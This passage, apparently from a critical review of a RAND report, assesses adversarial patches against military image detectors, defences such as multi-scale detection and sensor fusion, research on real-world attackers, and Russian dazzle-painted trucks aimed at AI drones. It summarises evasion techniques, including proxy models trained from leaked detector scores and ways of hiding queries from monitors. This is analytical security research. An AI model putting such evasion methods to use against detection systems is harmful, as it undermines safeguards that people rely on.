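Zhang and colleagues argued that video would defeat even an excellent patch on a moving vehicle. If the patch works in 99% of frames, Blue still detects the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, or about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They considered this enough for a clever program to track the vehicle.

According to a note in the report, this figure rests on the assumption that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. On that assumption, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. But the vehicle, the light and the angle barely change in the thirtieth of a second between frames, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If only one frame per second counts as an independent test, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, and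 Blue waits 100 seconds on average for a detection.

Tracking is also harder than the report implies. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, and Blue would have to link isolated detections that look much like false alarms. The argument doesn't apply to a satellite that takes a single photograph.

However, a printed patch is unlikely to come close to a 99% success rate over a long drive. With a 70% success rate and one independent test per second, Red would stay hidden for ten seconds only 3% of the time. The basic point about video is therefore sound, but the 3.3 seconds is not a reliable estimate, and the Jeep test did not measure it.

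### Looking at several scales

Because patches are sensitive to scale, Zhang and colleagues proposed that Blue enlarge and shrink each image before analysing it, use separate detectors for different scales, and combine their results. A patch might fool one detector but probably not all of them, and a human could check any image where the results differed.

The test in which a 10.5% reduction cancelled the attack supports this idea. So does the fact that shrinking an image blends the patch into a few dull pixels while keeping the vehicle's outline. But most of the patches behind this evidence were computed for a single scale, and the team did not build or attack the multi-scale system. An opponent who expected the defence would compute a patch for all the scales at once. RAND's one attempt at a scale-resistant patch suggests this might be difficult, but Du and colleagues varied the size while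 computing their patches, and those patches worked.

Each extra detector in this defence also gives Blue more false alarms and takes more computing time. If that burden is too great, the report suggests a single model that can identify targets at the smallest possible scale. Such a model would have fewer pixels to work with on every vehicle, including those without patches.

### Combining different sensors

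The report's last defence is data fusion, which means combining data from different sensors. A printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect a radar or a radio receiver, so Red would have to defeat all three. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which Blue accepts whatever at least two of the three sensors agree on.

Zhang and colleagues used a fatal accident to show why combining sensors may not be enough. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record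 of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

RAND's team drew two lessons from the Uber collision. First, a majority vote among the sensors could have failed, since two of the three sensor systems did not identify the pedestrian correctly, and a case that is unusual for one sensor may be unusual for another. Second, a good fusion system should remember objects over time, matching each new detection to something it has already seen even if the label has changed. Uber later altered its software to keep an object's earlier positions, and the investigators reported that this change would have prevented the collision.

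The accident is an imperfect test of sensor voting, because Uber's software apparently did not use it. By the report's reading, the software relied on whichever sensor had made a detection at the time. Its failure to keep earlier positions explains the crash better than the way it combined the sensors, and nobody was trying to deceive the car.

A stronger objection to majority voting is that it can fail in RAND's own scenario, which assumes only that *at least one* of Blue's sensors detects the object. If exactly one does, it loses the vote and Blue misses the target.

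Suppose, for illustration, that each of three sensors independently misses an object 10% of the time. A majority vote then misses it 2.8% of the time. If a patch blinds the camera completely, both remaining sensors have to detect the object, and the miss rate rises to 19%. If Blue instead investigates anything that any sensor reports, the miss rate is only 0.1% with all three sensors working and 1% with the camera blinded. But if each sensor also raises a false alarm on 1% of empty scenes, this rule produces about a hundred times as many false alarms as voting does, and humans have to check them all.

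The assumption of independence is again optimistic. Fog or darkness affects only some sensors, but a garage may hide a vehicle from both the camera and the radar, and a crew's radio silence leaves the voice software with nothing to analyse. Red also doesn't need an adversarial attack for every sensor, since it could use a patch against the camera and cruder methods against the others, such as the lower sampling rate that greatly reduced performance in RAND's voice experiment.

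One of the report's three key findings is that sensor fusion can further reduce the risk, but Zhang and colleagues did not build or test a fusion system. They showed that fusion is a sensible precaution and that a careless version can fail, but did not quantify how much protection a good one would give.

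## What real attackers do: threat-model critiques, surveys and the war in Ukraine

RAND's case rests partly on the prediction that an enemy with something to hide will pick the cheapest method that works, which will seldom be a computed pattern. Critics of adversarial machine learning had been saying much the same about civilian attackers since at least 2018. By 2026 the war in Ukraine had provided some evidence about military attackers.

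### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the same contest. The attacker receives a picture picked at random, may change it only by a small fixed amount, and wins if the model then mislabels it. Gilmer and colleagues called such contests toy games. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible and could not find a convincing one. (One of them was Ian Goodfellow, whose panda had helped to make the contest popular.)

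Gilmer's team pointed out that a vandal could knock over a stop sign instead of adding the subtle marks that researchers often warn could make a self-driving car ignore it. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light. Real attackers already use simple methods like this. People who stream pirated boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers put up with the result.

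Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to armies. But a crude attack that works still defeats the AI, and a detector that anyone can fool is worse than one that only an expert can fool. Gilmer and colleagues showed that crude attacks can beat the best defence then known for a model that reads handwritten digits. When they altered only the background, the defended model got every picture wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

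Some crude methods fool AI but not people. RAND could reply that AI adds no new weakness because a tarpaulin fools human analysts too, but a line across a digit can make a classifier misread it when no person would. Crude methods are cheap, which is a good reason to expect few computed attacks but not to trust the detector.

Gilmer's team also discussed drivers who want to avoid speeding tickets. A licence plate that confuses only the software gains the driver little, because a person can review the photograph. A spray or cover that also stops people from reading the plate is a better choice. In the RAND scenario, by contrast, Blue's analysts check only what the AI flags, so Red can use a pattern that people would easily notice, provided that the AI misses it.

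### Looking for attackers who compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a similar case from commercial data in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), which appeared seventeen days after RAND's report. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022 the detector had given about 9,000 phishing pages scores too close to its threshold for an automatic decision. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team's website has screenshots of 100 other pages that the team classed as evasive. The people who made those pages had used decades-old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

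This sample could have missed the most skilful attackers altogether, because it contains pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good computed attack would push a page well past the detector's decision boundary, and the detector would pass it with confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues asked on one of their slides, "Do real attackers compute gradients?", and answered that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

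Their evidence on the effort attacks take is more persuasive. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect. The winners needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese's team also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none measured the human work.

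Later writers have relied heavily on this research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It cites Apruzzese's team for this, so the statement does not come from a new search.

### The nurse and the 24,749 records

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complained that reviewers hold attacks to a much lower standard than defences. For example, they criticised a published attack on a model that a hospital uses to spot staff who open patient records without a good reason. The attacker, say a nurse, wants to read one particular record and makes a series of other requests as cover, chosen so that the model flags neither those requests nor the one for that record.

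The published attack assumes that the nurse has full knowledge of the model. When the nurse also had the hospital's complete access log, the attack hid the target request 77% of the time and the cover requests 100% of the time. With 30% of the log, the rates fell to 70% and 25%. Even that much is a lot for the nurse to know, because it amounts to about 24,749 of an average week's 82,498 requests. Eykholt's team noted that a physician sees about 20 patients a day, or 140 in a seven-day week.

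That estimate assumes one request per patient and ignores what the nurse might learn from colleagues. But even ten times as many requests would be under 6% of what the attack needs. Anyone who could obtain both the model and the log probably works in the IT department and could bypass the detector.

Eykholt and colleagues also looked at four cases from outside the academic literature. In three of them the attackers were security researchers:

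- One group found source code and passwords belonging to Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, on a badly configured server. They could have used these to obtain the model.
- Another noticed that Proofpoint, an email security company, was writing its model's scores into the headers of emails. They collected the scores, trained a proxy model and used it to get past the filter.
- A team at Kaspersky attacked its own company's malware detector, also through a proxy.

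The fourth case was a crime committed in China in 2018. Two fraudsters used a deepfake app to animate photographs of real people, then fed the videos into a face-recognition system from a modified phone that bypassed the camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

In each case the attackers first found a leak or a way to try inputs as often as they liked. RAND's Red has neither. An army can sometimes get a rough substitute for queries by seeing which of its vehicles the enemy hits, but it learns much less about a surveillance system that only watches.

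### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, tried to measure attackers' access directly by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. Between April and July 2023, they asked what an outsider could see or change in one of each person's projects, and compared the answers with what six kinds of attack require. These include poisoning, model theft and evasion (the usual term in security research for adversarial attacks on a finished model).

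All six attacks were possible against some of the systems. For evasion, outsiders had enough access for a white-box attack in 4.1% of replies and for a black-box attack in 34.6%, where black-box includes attackers who can query the model. But Grosse and colleagues judged that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they really do. Most of the black-box attacks they compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, while 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries and 15.6% allowed fewer than 100.

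The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system whose owner allows a million. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries.

Red's position in the RAND scenario matches one described in only 7.4% of survey replies, in which outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the model's output or anything else. An attacker in that position has to rely on transfer, which Grosse's team said deserves more study when the attacker knows neither the model nor the data. RAND's CIFAR-10 test was a small study of this case, and such an attacker did nearly as well as one who knew everything.

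Few of these figures apply to an army. The respondents worked for companies, and the questions covered only access that owners allow, whereas a foreign intelligence service would try to steal what owners withhold.

### Why many researchers assume the worst

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised anyone testing a defence to assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. It allows the defender a small secret, such as an encryption key, but the secret must be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system.

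By this rule, RAND's shelved models do fairly well because they are easy to replace, but its pixel scrambling does badly because changing the shuffle presumably requires retraining the network.

The main argument for such strictness is that past defences have failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted and got around seven of them. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker but leave the model's mistakes in place, so an attacker who finds those mistakes another way still succeeds. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is of very little use.

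Eykholt and colleagues argued that this pushes researchers to look for a perfect model and ignore ordinary security measures, such as watching for suspicious queries. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a black-box method that needed about 63 queries on average. A simple monitor that looked for near-identical queries caught the attacker in 76 of 100 trials. Attackers can hide their queries among innocent ones, but this takes longer, and they have to guess how far back the monitor checks.

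Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the trade-off into a formula. Hardened models are usually less accurate on normal inputs. If a missed attack costs no more than any other error, and training costs nothing extra, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is:

z = A · p

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks and z is the accuracy lost by hardening the model. If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, a hardened model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff's team therefore advised most companies against hardening.

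But the team also pointed out that a missed attack can do far more harm than an ordinary error, and a missed missile launcher surely would. If it does 100 times as much harm, the same model justifies a loss of about 48 points of accuracy. If attacks also make up only one input in 10,000, the figure drops back to 0.9. These figures overstate the case for hardening, because the model assumes that attacks never work on a hardened system. Still, they show that the advice to companies settles little for Blue, which would rarely face attacks but would suffer great harm from missing one.

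Gilmer, Apruzzese and RAND mostly ask what attackers will probably do, while Carlini's group asks what a defence must survive before anyone should rely on it. Their practical advice can still coincide. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a study of neural networks and similar systems from Germany's federal office for information security, assumes a strong attacker. It concludes that an attacker who adapts may get round any single published defence, so a system needs several protections at different levels. RAND recommended much the same when it called for combined sensors and response teams.

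The difference matters more for digital delivery, which RAND left out. The Chinese tax fraudsters, a civilian example, preferred quiet tampering to destruction. They put false images directly into the software and needed the system to keep working, because a broken one would not have approved anyone. Red would similarly want Blue to keep trusting an AI that reports nothing.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, from Sandia National Laboratories, describes this as a change in intruders' goals. Instead of only stealing data or gaining privileges, they may try to slow an AI system, flood it with false positives or lower its accuracy. The survey nevertheless cites RAND and Grosse's team approvingly for the point that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice.

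These two positions are compatible. An intruder who can edit Blue's data could delete the detections, so Blue would miss the launcher even if RAND's doubts about computed attacks are correct.

### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

In late May 2026, photographs of oddly painted Russian army trucks began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two designs, one with zebra-like stripes and one with swirling leaf shapes. Both were white and covered most of the truck, including the wheels. They resemble the dazzle paint that Britain's navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

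The zebra paint on Russian trucks is probably meant to fool software. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said it was meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply convoys. The Hornet has AI-assisted targeting in the last phase of its flight. Newdick thought the paint was more likely meant for the earlier phase, when a drone searches for something to attack.

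Todd Humphreys, who heads the Radionavigation Laboratory (RNL) at the University of Texas at Austin, explained in RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images on which the classifier was trained. Most of the phishing pages that the commercial detector had difficulty with were unusual in the same way. This approach requires no computation, and none of these accounts suggests that Russia did any. Woo and Lee's digital tests make the effect plausible, since random patterns on or around a car more than halved a detector's score.

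Russia had tried something similar before. From about August 2023 its air force laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers, apparently to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored picture. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. But she was speaking about such models in general, and a weapon that matches pictures may not use a neural network at all, so the tyres are weaker evidence of an attack on AI than the trucks are.

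No measured effect of the paint on hit rates is known. One of the Russian bloggers doubted that it would have any effect on modern algorithms. There are good reasons for doubt:

- Many drones also carry thermal cameras, which detect a warm engine whatever the colour of the truck.
- People often still approve the strike, and a striped truck is easier for a person to notice.
- Newdick pointed out that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

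Humphreys expected that even if the paint worked, no single design would work for long. Ukraine would retrain its software on thousands of images of striped trucks, Russia would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. It is less clear who would gain from this cycle. Gilmer's team argued that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker moves first, because the defender can collect examples and train on them. But repainting a truck is cheap, and RAND estimated that a countermeasure takes days to weeks to develop. Moore worried that programmers could spend a lot of time on this for very little gain. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, also warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

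So far this fits RAND's expectations quite well. The Russian army used paint, which requires no access to the enemy's model, and it will probably have to keep changing the design. But the trucks are also evidence against taking the report as reassurance. Somebody in the Russian army thought the drones' software was good enough to be a threat and weak enough to be fooled by paint. The stripes are a cheap method aimed at the AI itself, and they make a truck more visible to people. They don't fit well into the contrast RAND drew between adversarial attacks and older ways of hiding, because they are both.

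A strike drone also flies right up to its target, so its camera will eventually resolve even a fine pattern. Computed patterns should therefore have a better chance against strike drones, at least in the last seconds of flight, than against the distant surveillance aircraft in RAND's example. Russia could presumably also recover software from drones that crash without exploding, much as Comiter predicted, and so gain the knowledge of the model that RAND's Red lacks.

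Somebody would have to fly the same drone against painted and unpainted vehicles and count the misses to find out whether the paint works, because photographs of painted trucks can't show that. SABER, DARPA's programme for testing battlefield AI, is the obvious place for such a trial.
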